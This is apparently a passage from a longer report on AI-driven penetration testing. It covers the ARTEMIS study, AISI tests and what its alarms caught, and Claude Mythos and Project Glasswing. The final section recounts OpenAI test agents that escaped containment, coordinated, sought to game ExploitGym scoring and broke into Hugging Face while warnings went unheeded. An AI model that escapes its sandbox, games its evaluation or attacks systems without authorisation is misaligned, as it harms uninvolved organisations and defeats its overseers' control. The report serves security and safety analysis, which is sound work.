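| Best professional | 13 | 13 | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS with several companies' models | 11 | 9 | 95.2 |
| Second-best professional | 8 | 8 | 90.0 |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 11 | 6 | 53.2 |
| Codex with GPT-5 | 7 | 4 | 38.6 |
| Lowest-scoring professional | 3 | 3 | 25.4 |
| CyAgent, a simpler scaffold, with GPT-5 | 5 | 4 | 19.4 |

The better version of ARTEMIS came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. That placing doesn't depend much on the scoring formula, since it also came second on severity alone, and third on difficulty alone or on the number of valid reports. The winner had done a lot of reconnaissance before getting access to the test machine, which no other tester is reported to have done. Each version of ARTEMIS ran only once, so another run of either version might have ended several places higher or lower.

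In the study's best-known cost comparison, Lin and colleagues write that certain versions of ARTEMIS cost $18 an hour, against $60 for a professional. But the $18 version used only GPT-5 and came seventh, while the version that came second cost $59 an hour, barely less than a professional. Neither ARTEMIS figure includes the cost of the researcher who watched every session, ready to stop it, or of the university IT staff who monitored the network.

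The scaffold made a large difference on the real network but hardly any on standard hacking puzzles. With GPT-5, ARTEMIS solved 48.6% of the puzzles and CyAgent 45.9%, a gap the researchers attribute to chance. On the university network, GPT-5 scored 53.2 points with ARTEMIS and 19.4 with CyAgent. CyAgent stopped after less than two hours, and Codex after less than 20 minutes.

Incalmo did even worse on the university network, where it got stuck in early reconnaissance and found nothing. It had reached at least one target on 37 of 40 practice networks. The switch from Sonnet 4 to GPT-5 may have contributed, though the researchers blame Incalmo's rigid plan of tasks.

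These models are all old now, and stronger ones were already available when Lin and colleagues published the study at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. The scores are a poor guide to what the models of late 2026 can do, but the kinds of mistakes the older models made are still worth knowing about.

### False reports and missed routes

The ten professionals submitted 71 reports, of which one was false and one was a duplicate. The two versions of ARTEMIS submitted 22 reports, of which six were false and one was a duplicate. In one kind of error, the agent tried a manufacturer's default password and received a response code that normally means success. It reported that it had logged in, but the server had sent it back to the login page, which anyone looking at the screen would have seen immediately.

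Judging by their titles, one of the runner-up's two false reports claimed access to a database through a shared folder, and the other claimed that reused passwords opened several systems. Both are the kind of step that links one weakness to the next in an attack chain. ARTEMIS submitted both reports even though it had a module for reproducing findings.

Lin and colleagues also noticed that the best professionals tended to use a foothold to go deeper, while ARTEMIS usually reported it and moved on. For example, some Windows machines had an attached device that let administrators control them through a web page. Eight of the ten professionals found that anyone could use such a device to run programs on the machine. ARTEMIS couldn't work properly with the graphical page, so it reported some minor faults in the page's settings and missed this flaw.

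ARTEMIS works through text commands, and this weakness sometimes became an advantage. Six professionals got into a server through its management page, but none got into an older server with the same flaw, because modern browsers refused to open a page with outdated encryption. ARTEMIS ignored the encryption problem and got in.

The study is therefore good evidence that an agent could find real flaws on a large working network in 2025. It is much weaker evidence about chaining, because the score adds up individual vulnerabilities, so an agent could have come second without linking any of them.

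To find out why ARTEMIS had missed some flaws, the researchers gave the GPT-5 version hints about four that the professionals had found. With a suitable hint, it found each of them at least once. This suggests that it could exploit these flaws but failed to identify where to look. It often found a less important flaw on the same machine, reported that, and moved on.

Researchers could study these misses only because other people had tested the same network. Together, the professionals found 49 different vulnerabilities, but none of them reported more than 13. If the university had hired just one of them for ten hours, it would have learned of about a quarter of the known vulnerabilities at best. Most of the 49 were reported by only one or two people, so there were probably others that nobody found.

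Conde, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *From Controlled to the Wild*, explain why tests of realistic systems seldom include a reliable count of misses. Nobody has a complete list of the flaws to compare with the agent's report. An apparent false alarm may be a real flaw missing from the list, so experts have to check unexpected findings and update it. Most of the researchers work for Ethiack, a Portuguese penetration-testing company, but this difficulty affects human testers just as much.

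They also warn that one run of an agent is rarely representative, because small differences early on can send it along a completely different path. They recommend running it several times and pooling the distinct flaws, because an agent that has mediocre results in each run may still find many flaws in total if it finds different ones each time.

Pooling also allows a rough estimate of how many flaws are still undiscovered. Suppose the clinics run two independent tests. The first finds 10 flaws and the second finds 8, including 4 that the first also found. The second test therefore found 40% of the first test's flaws. If it also found about 40% of all the flaws, there are about 20 in total (8 ÷ 0.4). The two tests together found 14, so about 6 remain. The true number is probably higher, because both tests tend to find the easy flaws, which inflates the overlap. Two runs of the same model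 may also miss the same flaws.

An organisation could make the same estimate from a code review and a simulated attack on one system. AISI had the material to do this, but it didn't publish how the findings of its three methods overlapped. Knowing what the code review found that the attackers missed would be just as useful.

The evidence on the government's pilots has a similar gap. At the end of November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said there were signs that AI tools had enabled a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions. If the pilots had examined the code of the affected systems, they might have missed something worth studying. CNA reports both the attack and the pilot, but doesn't say whether the pilot had covered those systems.

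The three studies differ in other ways that limit what anyone can conclude from them.

| | AISI's cloud test | Government hackathons | ARTEMIS comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the testers examined | A staging copy and its code | Public code from nine organisations | A live network of about 8,000 machines |
| What they had at the start | A researcher's access | The code | A student's account |
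| Was there a code review to compare? | Yes | It was all code review | No |
| Was there a human comparison? | No | No | Ten professionals |
| Did they publish misses? | No | No | Yes, against one another's findings |

All the hosts volunteered, and their systems may be better protected than average. AISI employs specialists in AI hacking, and the code in the hackathons had passed security checks before publication. But organisations have less reason to write about a test that found nothing interesting, so published tests probably make the method look more productive than it usually is.

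### What the alarms registered

The test also showed what AISI's defences could detect, because the staging copy had the same monitoring as the working platform. A basic commercial alerting product flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity as a security event. A more advanced system, which scanned the cloud environment and had sensors on the machines, flagged some of it, namely unexpected traffic from the staging environment and repeated attempts to take on other credentials.

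A code review couldn't have produced this result, because it involves no attack for the alarms to detect. For an organisation that pays for monitoring, this may be one of the strongest reasons to run a simulated attack. The two products faced the same attack, and AISI now knows which kinds of behaviour each one misses.

Flagging part of an attack doesn't necessarily stop it, however. AISI doesn't say which of the five steps set off an alert, or how long a person would have taken to respond. A quick security team might have prevented the theft if the alert came at the second step, but by the fifth the attacker might already have had the data. The goals AISI describes also didn't include staying hidden, so an agent trying to avoid attention might have set off fewer alerts.

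In the ARTEMIS comparison, the university's IT staff knew about the test and approved flagged actions that they would otherwise have blocked. That was sensible, because the researchers wanted to know what the testers could find, but ARTEMIS's second-place finish also leaves open how well it would do against defenders who were trying to stop it.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took over Zero Energy, the hardest of AISI's practice networks, in every completed run, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* (December 2026). The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never took it over. Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy has strong security controls and no route planted by its builders.

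This largely answers the objection that models succeed in practice networks only because someone has left a route for them. However, the testers had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, and Zero Energy is an imitation. Peter Haigh of the NCSC cautions that the result doesn't show that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. He adds that many real company networks may be less secure than this one.

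### From a report to a repair

A model can write a convincing report about a vulnerability that doesn't exist. *From Capability to Assurance in Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (2026) points out that a client who receives such a report pays for unnecessary repairs and stops trusting the tester. Capturing a flag proves that an agent succeeded in a practice network, but a report about a client's system needs separate proof.

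Suppose that an AI review of the clinics' code produces 200 reports rated high, of which 10 describe real problems. If an engineer needs half an hour to check each report, she will spend 100 hours in total, or 10 hours per real problem. If a second model first removes 80% of the false reports but also 10% of the real ones, she will have 47 left to check, which takes about 24 hours, but she will miss one of the 10 real problems. These numbers are invented because neither AISI nor the government published the actual figures.

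The lost problem might also have been part of an attack chain. That is why Melissa Vice, who runs a US Department of Defense programme for reporting vulnerabilities, warns in MeriTalk's *How DoD VDP Is Using AI to Improve DIB Cybersecurity* against looking only at the critical findings. The hackathon team that began with conventional scanners reduced this risk by looking for attack paths before the final check.

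A demonstrated chain is easier to act on than a list of alerts because much of the checking is already done. If an agent has read another user's data, the system's owner knows that an attacker could too. The owner can also see what is at stake and block whichever step is easiest. After the repair, testers can rerun the attack to see whether it still works. AISI found that methods that took more human preparation gave more conclusive results that were easier to act on.

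An attack chain covers much less than the long, noisy list of findings from a code review, which may include parts of several attacks that the agent never tried. An organisation with enough staff could use the review's findings as leads and have an agent test the most promising ones on a staging copy, combining the review's wide coverage with proof from actual attacks.

People still have to decide which settings are mistakes. *JAF* (2026), which describes AI agents that sort cloud misconfigurations, says that distinguishing an unnecessary permission from one the software needs requires knowledge of both the software and its surroundings. For example, an outsider couldn't tell whether somebody gave the clinics' service account access to every clinic's backups by mistake or so that the head office could restore any clinic's records in an emergency. The agent can prove that the permission is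 dangerous, but someone at the clinics has to decide whether they can do without it.

The number of findings is also a poor measure of how much danger an organisation has avoided. *AI finds plenty of security flaws* (Joos, 2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck, in a count for the first half of 2026, traced 1,061 published vulnerabilities to AI-assisted discovery and confirmed that attackers had used 14 of them, or 1.3%. That is about the same as the rate for vulnerabilities in general. The count covers published vulnerabilities, so it may not apply to one organisation's cloud settings. Still, an owner with hundreds of findings can expect that most will never matter, though it is difficult to work out which ones will.

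Repairs take time too. The Record reports that a central UK monitoring service covers about 6,000 public organisations and helps them resolve about 400 confirmed vulnerabilities a month. The hackathons produced about as many findings in a month from only nine organisations. Many of those findings were probably less serious than those the service handles, but if thousands of organisations reviewed their code this way, the people who repair it could easily fall behind.

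The government has made some progress in fixing weaknesses faster. AI minister Kanishka Narayan said in October that the monitoring service had helped cut the time to fix identified weaknesses from 50 days to eight, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The Record reports a narrower result, that the median fell from about 50 days to eight for critical weaknesses involving internet domain names. These are often quicker to repair than flaws in a service's design.

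IT之家's *英国政府用 AI 对计算机系统进行安全测试，揪出 1300 多个安全漏洞*, a Chinese summary of a British newspaper report, cites experts who say that occasional scans like Project Dromos can't keep up with attackers who search for weaknesses around the clock. AISI plans to repeat its own exercise as models change. Monthly repeats would cost less than £12,000 a year in tokens at the first exercise's prices, but it would be much harder to spare the engineers who check the reports every month.

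## What Claude Mythos found, and what it shows about infrastructure

On 25 April 2026, while the crypto industry was still dealing with that month's thefts, CoinDesk published *How Anthropic's Mythos model is forcing the crypto industry to rethink everything about security*. According to Nijkerk's (2026) summary in CoinDesk's newsletter, *The Protocol*, crypto companies had concentrated on auditing smart contracts, but Claude Mythos belonged to a new class of AI systems "built to simulate adversaries". It explores how protocols interact and tests how small weaknesses can combine into real attacks. The article therefore argued that companies also had to examine their keys, signing services, bridges and price feeds.

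The thefts from Bybit, Drift and Kelp support the article's claim about crypto companies, but they are no evidence for or against its claim about Mythos.

### Three reactions from the industry

Paul Vijender, head of security at the risk-management firm Gauntlet, told CoinDesk that he worries less about contract exploits than about AI-assisted attacks on people and infrastructure. In remarks that Claw Times reproduces, he adds that DeFi protocols build on one another, so a minor vulnerability in one can become critical across many. Losses from the Kelp theft had just spread to Aave, a large DeFi lender, which needed about $200 million to cover bad debt even though the single-verifier setting was on Kelp's bridge.

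Stani Kulechov, who founded Aave Labs, said that AI would only intensify existing conditions, because DeFi had always faced well-funded, motivated attackers and already ran at the speed of computers. Digital Today reports that Aave uses AI for simulations and code review alongside human audits.

Hayden Adams, the head of Uniswap Labs, which develops a large crypto exchange protocol, said, "We haven't tested Mythos yet," but he was interested in what it could do. He expected AI tools to widen the gap between projects that test their systems before launch and those that don't.

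These positions are compatible, because Vijender is talking about where attacks will happen and Kulechov about whether AI changes their nature. But none of the three men offered a test result. Nijkerk's newsletter mentions that Coinbase and Binance had reportedly approached Anthropic about testing Mythos, but that is only a request for access.

### How cryptography became crypto infrastructure

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April. The next day, CoinDesk explained what the model might mean for DeFi in an article still available as Cryptonewz's *Move over bitcoin and quantum risks* (2026). The article drew on Anthropic's technical account, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), and made two connections.

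One link to infrastructure was through cryptography libraries, the shared software that other programs use to encrypt data and check identities. Carlini and colleagues reported weaknesses in how popular libraries implement TLS (which protects web traffic), AES-GCM (an encryption method) and SSH (which administrators use to log in to remote servers). Exchanges and DeFi websites depend on all three. The bugs were in particular libraries, so their developers can fix them without anyone having to give up TLS.

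The other connection is weaker. Carlini and colleagues warned that some defences work mainly by making an attack tedious, and that a model can get through tedious work quickly. They were discussing protections inside software, but Cryptonewz extends the warning to rules that require several people to approve a transaction, to compulsory delays, and to audits. A model can't shorten a two-day delay or supply an approval without the key. An attacker can trick the people who approve, as happened at Drift, but that doesn't depend on doing tedious work quickly.

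By 29 April, the newsletter was saying that models like Mythos had found weaknesses in the technology that protects crypto platforms' keys and carries messages between systems. This probably refers to the same cryptography libraries, but a reader could easily think somebody had tested an exchange's key storage.

Carlini and colleagues describe Claude Mythos as a general-purpose language model that Anthropic did not explicitly train to have these hacking abilities, so the phrase "built to simulate adversaries" doesn't fit Anthropic's account either. They attribute the abilities to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy.

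### What Anthropic tested in April

In most of the tests, the model attacked one program at a time. The researchers put the program and its source code in a container, isolated from the internet and other machines, and asked the model to find a vulnerability. It read the code, guessed where a flaw might be, ran the program to check, and wrote a report if it found one. To avoid hundreds of reports of the same bug, the researchers had each copy of the model concentrate on a different file, starting with those the model had ranked as most likely to contain flaws. Another copy then discarded findings that were real but trivial.

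For closed software, the model first reconstructed plausible source code from the compiled program. The researchers also did this work offline, so the simulated attacker had no employees to deceive, passwords to find or second machine to reach.

| Target | What the model achieved | Where it stopped |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security | Found a 27-year-old bug that lets outsiders crash a machine | A crash gives the attacker no access |
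| FFmpeg, widely used video software | Found a 16-year-old bug that automated tools and reviewers had missed | The bug would probably be hard to exploit |
| FreeBSD, another operating system | Took full control of a server from outside, without an account | The server must be running a particular file-sharing service |
| The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system | Went from an ordinary account to full control | Several thousand scans produced no working exploit from outside |
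| Software that runs virtual machines | Found a bug that lets one virtual machine corrupt its host's memory | The model couldn't build a working exploit |
| Web applications | Found ways to log in without a password or to become an administrator | The flaws were unpatched, so Anthropic withheld the details |

Mythos found the OpenBSD bug in a search that took a thousand runs and cost just under $20,000. The search also produced several dozen other findings. Cryptonewz mentions a cost of under $50, but that covers only the run that found the bug, and nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

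Carlini and colleagues write that, from the source code, they might have judged the FreeBSD flaw impossible to exploit, because a standard protection should have blocked it. The protection did not cover that piece of code, and they noticed this only because the model had built a working exploit. Attacking can therefore reveal something that reading the code misses, even when the whole problem is in one program.

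### Chains inside one machine

Most operating systems have several layers of defence, so one vulnerability often isn't enough to take control of a machine. The Linux kernel, for example, places its code and data at unpredictable positions in memory, so an attacker who can alter that memory also needs a bug that reveals where to make the change. Carlini and colleagues have nearly a dozen examples in which Mythos Preview combined two, three or four vulnerabilities to take control of a Linux machine.

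Browsers run a web page's code in a *sandbox*, a compartment that limits what the code can do to the rest of the computer. One of the model's exploits combined four vulnerabilities to escape both the browser's sandbox and the operating system's. In another case, the researchers worked with the model to extend a browser exploit so that visiting a web page was enough to give an attacker access to the operating system's core.

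These are real attack chains, and the last one crosses from one program into another, but each takes place on a single computer. An attack on the clinics depends on links that exist only in their network. CoinDesk writes of combining weaknesses "across systems", which makes the two kinds of attack sound alike.

Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits for flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, while an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, produced two in several hundred attempts. But the test used an imitation of part of the browser, without its sandbox, so these exploits alone would not have let an attacker take over a user's computer.

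Root.cz's *Nepublikovaný model Anthropicu sestavil exploity pro Chrome, Safari, Android, Windows i Linux* reports that an unreleased Anthropic model went further in October, combining four Chrome bugs so that loading a page was enough to start a program outside the sandbox. The model also got data from a locked Android phone and crashed Windows remotely. It did all this in a laboratory, and the manufacturers had fixed the flaws before Anthropic published.

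### What the May measurements added

In May, Cheng and colleagues published more systematic measurements of how well models turn a bug into an exploit, using two new academic tests and the smart-contract test SCONE-bench.

In ExploitBench, the browser test on which Kimi K3 did poorly, the model also receives the patch that later fixed each bug. The test uses software to check 16 separate abilities. For the more advanced ones, the software repeats the exploit with memory arranged differently each time, so a model can't pass by memorising a position. Across all its runs, Mythos Preview reached the highest level, running code it chose, on 21 of the 41 bugs. No other model reached that level with the same scaffold, and only one did with a different scaffold, on two bugs.

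ExploitGym covers 898 patched vulnerabilities in many programs and allows two hours for each, with some protections switched off. Mythos Preview exploited the intended vulnerability in 157 cases (17%), against 15 for Opus 4.6. In another 69 cases, it exploited a different vulnerability from the one it was given. The main result excludes these cases, although they would be just as useful to a real attacker.

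For one of the browser bugs, the model's exploit worked almost every time, while the exploits already in circulation worked only some of the time. That reliability matters in longer attacks because an attacker may get only one try before somebody notices.

Still, both academic tests start after somebody has found a bug. SCONE-bench requires the model to find the flaw itself, but supplies a contract that has one. Michael Egorov, co-founder of the DeFi project Curve Finance, thought that success with ordinary system software might not carry over to DeFi contracts, according to MGR Online's *เปิดตัว "AI Claude Mythos" ดาบสองคมคริปโตฯ กดต้นทุนเจาะระบบเหลือศูนย์*. Mythos Preview had by then exploited all 12 contracts in the updated SCONE-bench, so much of the ability evidently did carry over. The same doubt applies to infrastructure, and none of the three tests resolves it, because none includes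 an organisation's network.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic first limited Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. In an update on 22 May, *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company and its partners reported more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, an internet services company, had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. According to Anthropic, Cloudflare's staff considered the model's false-alarm rate better than that of human testers. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Opus 4.6.

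Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. The model reported 23,019 possible vulnerabilities and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from six outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of these:

- 1,587 (90.6%) were real.
- 1,094 (62.4%) were real and also deserved a high or critical rating.

The model was therefore much better at telling whether a bug existed than at judging how serious it was. It overrated the severity of almost a third of the real bugs. In April, Carlini and colleagues reported that reviewers agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 cases. The later sample is nearly nine times as large, so it is a better guide to how many of the unchecked reports matter.

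Anthropic had reported 530 high- or critical-severity bugs to maintainers (the people who look after open-source projects), who had patched 75 of them, or 14%. Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number: many reports were still within the customary 90 days before publication, some maintainers fix bugs without announcing it, and the people who write patches had too much to do. Some of them had asked Anthropic to slow down.

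Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 2 June that the project was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. The original partners had been using the model to scan their code. Anthropic said such models could also do penetration testing.

Anthropic publishes running totals for the open-source work, covering bugs of every severity. Coopersmith (2026) recorded the first figures in May in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and Anthropic (2026) gives the November figures.

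| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |

By November, the models had flagged 37,966 possible vulnerabilities, and outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of them. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports a much larger total from a survey of some of the partners, at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. Outsiders can't check most of these because the partners were largely examining their own code.

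### The critics

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) called the programme a fantastic publicity move but said it was untrue that Mythos finds vulnerabilities better than other models. He found it suspicious that almost nobody had patched the reported bugs. He also objected that Anthropic wouldn't release the details and expected people to trust it.

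Schneier's first objection has some support. Adversa AI, a security company, notes that another model detected the same FreeBSD flaw, though the company thinks complicated exploits still depend on the strongest models. However, Carlini and colleagues had run three of Anthropic's models once each on the same set of about 7,000 starting points in open-source software. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes in the two mildest categories, while Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each caused about 250 to 275. Mythos Preview also took full control of ten programs, which neither of the others did. The comparison leaves out other companies' models, but it is hard to reconcile with Schneier's flat denial. One of his readers pointed out that he couldn't be sure the claim was false without the data he was complaining about.

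Anthropic doesn't seem to have answered Schneier directly. Its May update had already explained the missing patches, but part of that explanation no longer applies, because the 90 days had run out by 20 August for everything reported by 22 May. Even if all 629 patches known in November were for those first 1,596 reports, 61% of the reports would still have had no known patch. But Anthropic had sent most of the early reports without checking them first, at maintainers' request, so some of the bugs may not have needed a patch.

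A low share of patches also reflects the capacity of the people doing the repairs more than the model's performance. Mozilla could fix 271 vulnerabilities because it was repairing its own browser, whereas many open-source maintainers are volunteers.

Anthropic partly addresses the secrecy by publishing a hash for each finding it has reported or plans to report. A hash is the kind of short code that dos Santos uses to protect an agent's records. When the details come out, anybody can check that Anthropic hasn't changed them since publishing the hash. But a hash can't show that the bug is real, as Carlini and colleagues acknowledge.

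VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the researcher Patrick Garrity, is harsher. It counts only 217 fixes among 37,966 findings and calls this a staggering failure. The comparison is unfair because Anthropic had told maintainers about only 5,087 of those findings. The 217 also comes from Anthropic's public list of individual findings, while its running total shows 629 fixes. The list may lag behind, since it gives details only when the disclosure period ends.

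Garrity also reports that findings marked as duplicates rose from two in September to more than 1,600 in November. He thinks other people are finding the bugs while Anthropic's reports wait in a queue. In September, VulnCheck had already identified 18 bugs that somebody had patched before Anthropic reported them. The delay is dangerous if attackers are finding the bugs too.

He also asks how Anthropic can say that 94.2% of the reviewed findings are true when so many are duplicates. Anthropic counts a bug as true if it exists, even if somebody else has already reported it or it is in code that nobody can normally reach. This is a reasonable way to measure whether the model invents bugs, but a poor guide to how many new dangers it has found.

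Maintainers can reach very different verdicts from reviewers. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the file-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports and had gone through 34. He had settled 25 of those, rejecting 19 as not vulnerabilities and confirming six as minor. VulnCheck lists the other nine as undecided. One project is a small sample, and by then Anthropic had introduced a scanner that leaves much of the checking to maintainers. Still, Stenberg has to decide whether a bug endangers anyone who uses curl, which is a different question from the reviewer's, whether the bug is real.

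Attackers have used only two of the 442 published vulnerabilities that Garrity traces to Anthropic. He takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated, but the number would also be low if the programme were working, because the purpose of finding bugs early is to fix them before anyone exploits them.

### From a bug in a program to a way into a company

The argument that connects all this to infrastructure is short:

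1. Mythos finds vulnerabilities in widely used software.
2. Companies' infrastructure runs on that software.
3. So Mythos finds flaws in companies' infrastructure.

The evidence for the first premise is strong, even if the critics are right about severity and duplicates. The second premise is hardly in doubt, since most companies use Linux servers, browsers and TLS. The conclusion follows if it means only that some of the software on a company's servers contains bugs that Mythos could find, but it needs further evidence if it means that Mythos has found, or would find, a way into a particular company.

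The FreeBSD flaw gives an outsider full control of a server. If the clinics have a FreeBSD server, the flaw matters to them only when the server runs the affected version, has the file-sharing service switched on, and lets an attacker send messages to that service. If the service is off, the bug is still on the server, but nobody can exploit it. Someone has to check the clinics' own settings to find out, and Anthropic's sealed containers didn't include those settings.

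Mythos's findings are good evidence that models like it could endanger a lot of infrastructure, but weak evidence of what is wrong with any particular company's. Suppose one company in 200 exposes a certain bug. The clinics would then have a 0.5% chance of being exposed, but an attacker who tried 10,000 companies could expect to find about 50 that were.

Models can also help establish what an attacker can reach. TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues* reports that Anthropic had Claude study 25 open-source projects in October. Claude listed more than 17,000 configuration options and looked for settings that expose code unnecessarily or weaken one another. In one program, a setting required users to prove their identity with a certificate, but a second setting that should only have delayed this check switched it off completely. The program had accepted this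 combination without a warning for 21 years. OpenSSH, which administrators use to log in to many servers, let strangers reach 4,500 lines of experimental code that was supposed to be disabled. Its developers put about a fifth of the program's code out of strangers' reach.

This is much closer to infrastructure than a search for memory bugs is, because it deals with settings and their combined effects. But it covers only which combinations a program allows, and only the clinics' own files show which one they chose.

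Software bugs can also reopen a route that defenders thought they had closed. Suppose the clinics repair weakness 3, so that ordinary users of the test machine can no longer change the nightly job. An attacker with an account there and one of the Linux exploits could take full control of the machine and change the job anyway. Neither an audit of the clinics' own code nor a review of their settings would reveal this. If a company repairs only the link that is cheapest to repair, an attacker who finds a bug that replaces that link can still complete the chain.

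The larger gap in the argument is that many weaknesses in infrastructure aren't software bugs. None of the five weaknesses on the consultant's original list was one. If a model found every bug in Linux, TLS and Chrome, and the developers fixed them overnight, the help-desk ticket would still contain the password, and Kelp's bridge would still have relied on a single verifier. The penetration testers at TrustedSec make a similar point about the retailers Target, Home Depot and TJ Maxx, which lost customers' card data years ago. The thieves got into the retailers' networks, found the payment terminals and copied the card numbers from the terminals' memory. Poor separation between parts of the networks made this possible, rather than a new kind of attack.

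Anthropic's May update contains one hint that Mythos Preview is useful against such problems. At a partner bank, the model helped stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after someone took over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls. That is a success in the layer that worries Vijender most, but it is a single case of detecting an attack, and Anthropic doesn't explain what the model did.

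Better support for CoinDesk's claim comes from outside Anthropic. Mythos Preview moved from machine to machine in AISI's practice networks, and frontier models found a real misconfiguration when they searched AISI's own cloud platform. Anthropic's customers may soon be able to add to this evidence. According to CNA, the programme that replaced Glasswing in October has a tier for authorised penetration testing and red-teaming. Organisations in that tier can use the models to test a working network, including its old tickets and forgotten permissions, as well as its source code.

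## When simulated attackers reached real systems

In July 2026, AI agents that were supposed to attack practice targets attacked real organisations that had not agreed to be tested. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. About two weeks later, a model in one of AISI's range tests tried to get malicious code into a real software project. These events are evidence of what models can do to systems that nobody prepared for them, and of the danger simulated attacks pose to outsiders.

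### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never intended to release on ExploitGym, where a model has to turn known bugs into working exploits. To measure the models' full ability, it had switched off the filters that normally block hacking. It started tens of thousands of agents in closed environments and intended each to work alone, without internet access. Some got out and reached one another and the internet.

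Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. One agent became a coordinator and gave out roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active. In scaffolds such as Cochise, people design this split between planning and execution, but here the agents arranged it themselves.

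The agents that started looking for ways to cheat usually had a task that was impossible to solve as intended. OpenAI reports that none of its models has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one of the other 700.

They didn't need to break into Hugging Face to cheat. Within hours, they had worked out how to generate the secret codes that count as proof of success. But they assumed the scoring program would also check how they had obtained the codes, and as far as METR knows, it didn't.

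*More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's summary, which describes the intrusion as an attempt to steal the test's solutions. METR concludes that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked. METR is probably right, because its researchers could read the agents' reasoning, while Hugging Face inferred the motive from the agents' actions.

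The main steps are familiar from the attack on the clinics. The table follows OpenAI's account.

| Date | What the agents gained | The weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 10 July | 14 users' credentials for Hugging Face | The credentials were in a public dataset |
| 11 July | Secrets from a server process that handles datasets | A flaw in how it handled a malicious dataset |
| 11 July | The ability to run commands, eventually on 41 of these processes | A second flaw in the same part of the system |
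| 11–12 July | Full control of a machine, and an administrator's access to a group of machines | Credentials on captured machines opened other systems |
| 11–13 July | Four private code repositories, some private data, and keys to internal services | Stolen keys also let the agents into the company's private network |

The agents took less than 13 hours to go from their first command on one process to controlling machines in several groups. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the recovered activity lasted about four and a half days, two and a half of them inside Hugging Face's systems. It consisted of 17,613 actions, an average of one every 22 seconds. The agents proposed a change to private source code, but it never reached the live platform.

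Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits a monitoring system that uses language models to separate real signals from daily noise. The company cut off the agents on 13 July and published the disclosure three days later, without knowing who was responsible. It had first tried to analyse the logs with commercial AI models, but their filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of attack commands. It used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own machines instead. The filters therefore hindered only the defenders, because the attacking models ran without them.

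OpenAI made the connection only on 20 July, after an alert about agents attacking its own research systems. It had received earlier warnings. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged agents in another ExploitGym run, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, responders found that agents had gained administrator rights to an internal service. They took it offline and made repairs, and the cyber evaluations resumed two days later. OpenAI acknowledges that it could have acted sooner on some of these signals.

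### What one break-in can prove

In many of the tests described so far, someone had given the agent a foothold or planted a route for it to find. At Hugging Face, which had no part in the test, the agents got in without either. They combined leaked credentials, software flaws and permissions on a live system that its owner was monitoring. OpenAI had already described this kind of chaining in its first statement. The incident shows that models can link weaknesses on working infrastructure as well as in practice networks.

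We can't calculate a success rate from a single break-in without knowing how many comparable organisations the agents tried to enter, and with how much effort. OpenAI mentions a variety of unsuccessful attempts but doesn't say how many there were. What 700 agents achieved also doesn't show what one agent could do with an ordinary token budget.

Agents that share discoveries are much more likely to complete a chain. Suppose an attack has five steps and each agent has only a 0.5% chance of solving any given step. An agent working alone would complete all five about three times in a trillion. If 700 agents try every step and share what they find, the chance that at least one solves a given step is 1 − 0.995⁷⁰⁰, or 97%, and the group has about an 86% chance of completing all five. These numbers are invented, and real agents tend to repeat one another's mistakes. Still, a model that fails a long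 attack on its own may succeed as part of a group, and the range results in earlier sections measured only agents working alone.

A code audit of the software that processes datasets might have found the flaws that the agents used to run commands, but not the users' credentials, which were in somebody's public dataset. Nor would it have shown how far an intruder could get with the credentials on a captured machine. OpenAI concludes that agents can combine weaknesses into routes that people miss when they assess each weakness separately. That is a reasonable reading of the attack, but it relies on hindsight, because neither company compares the route with the findings of an earlier audit or settings review.

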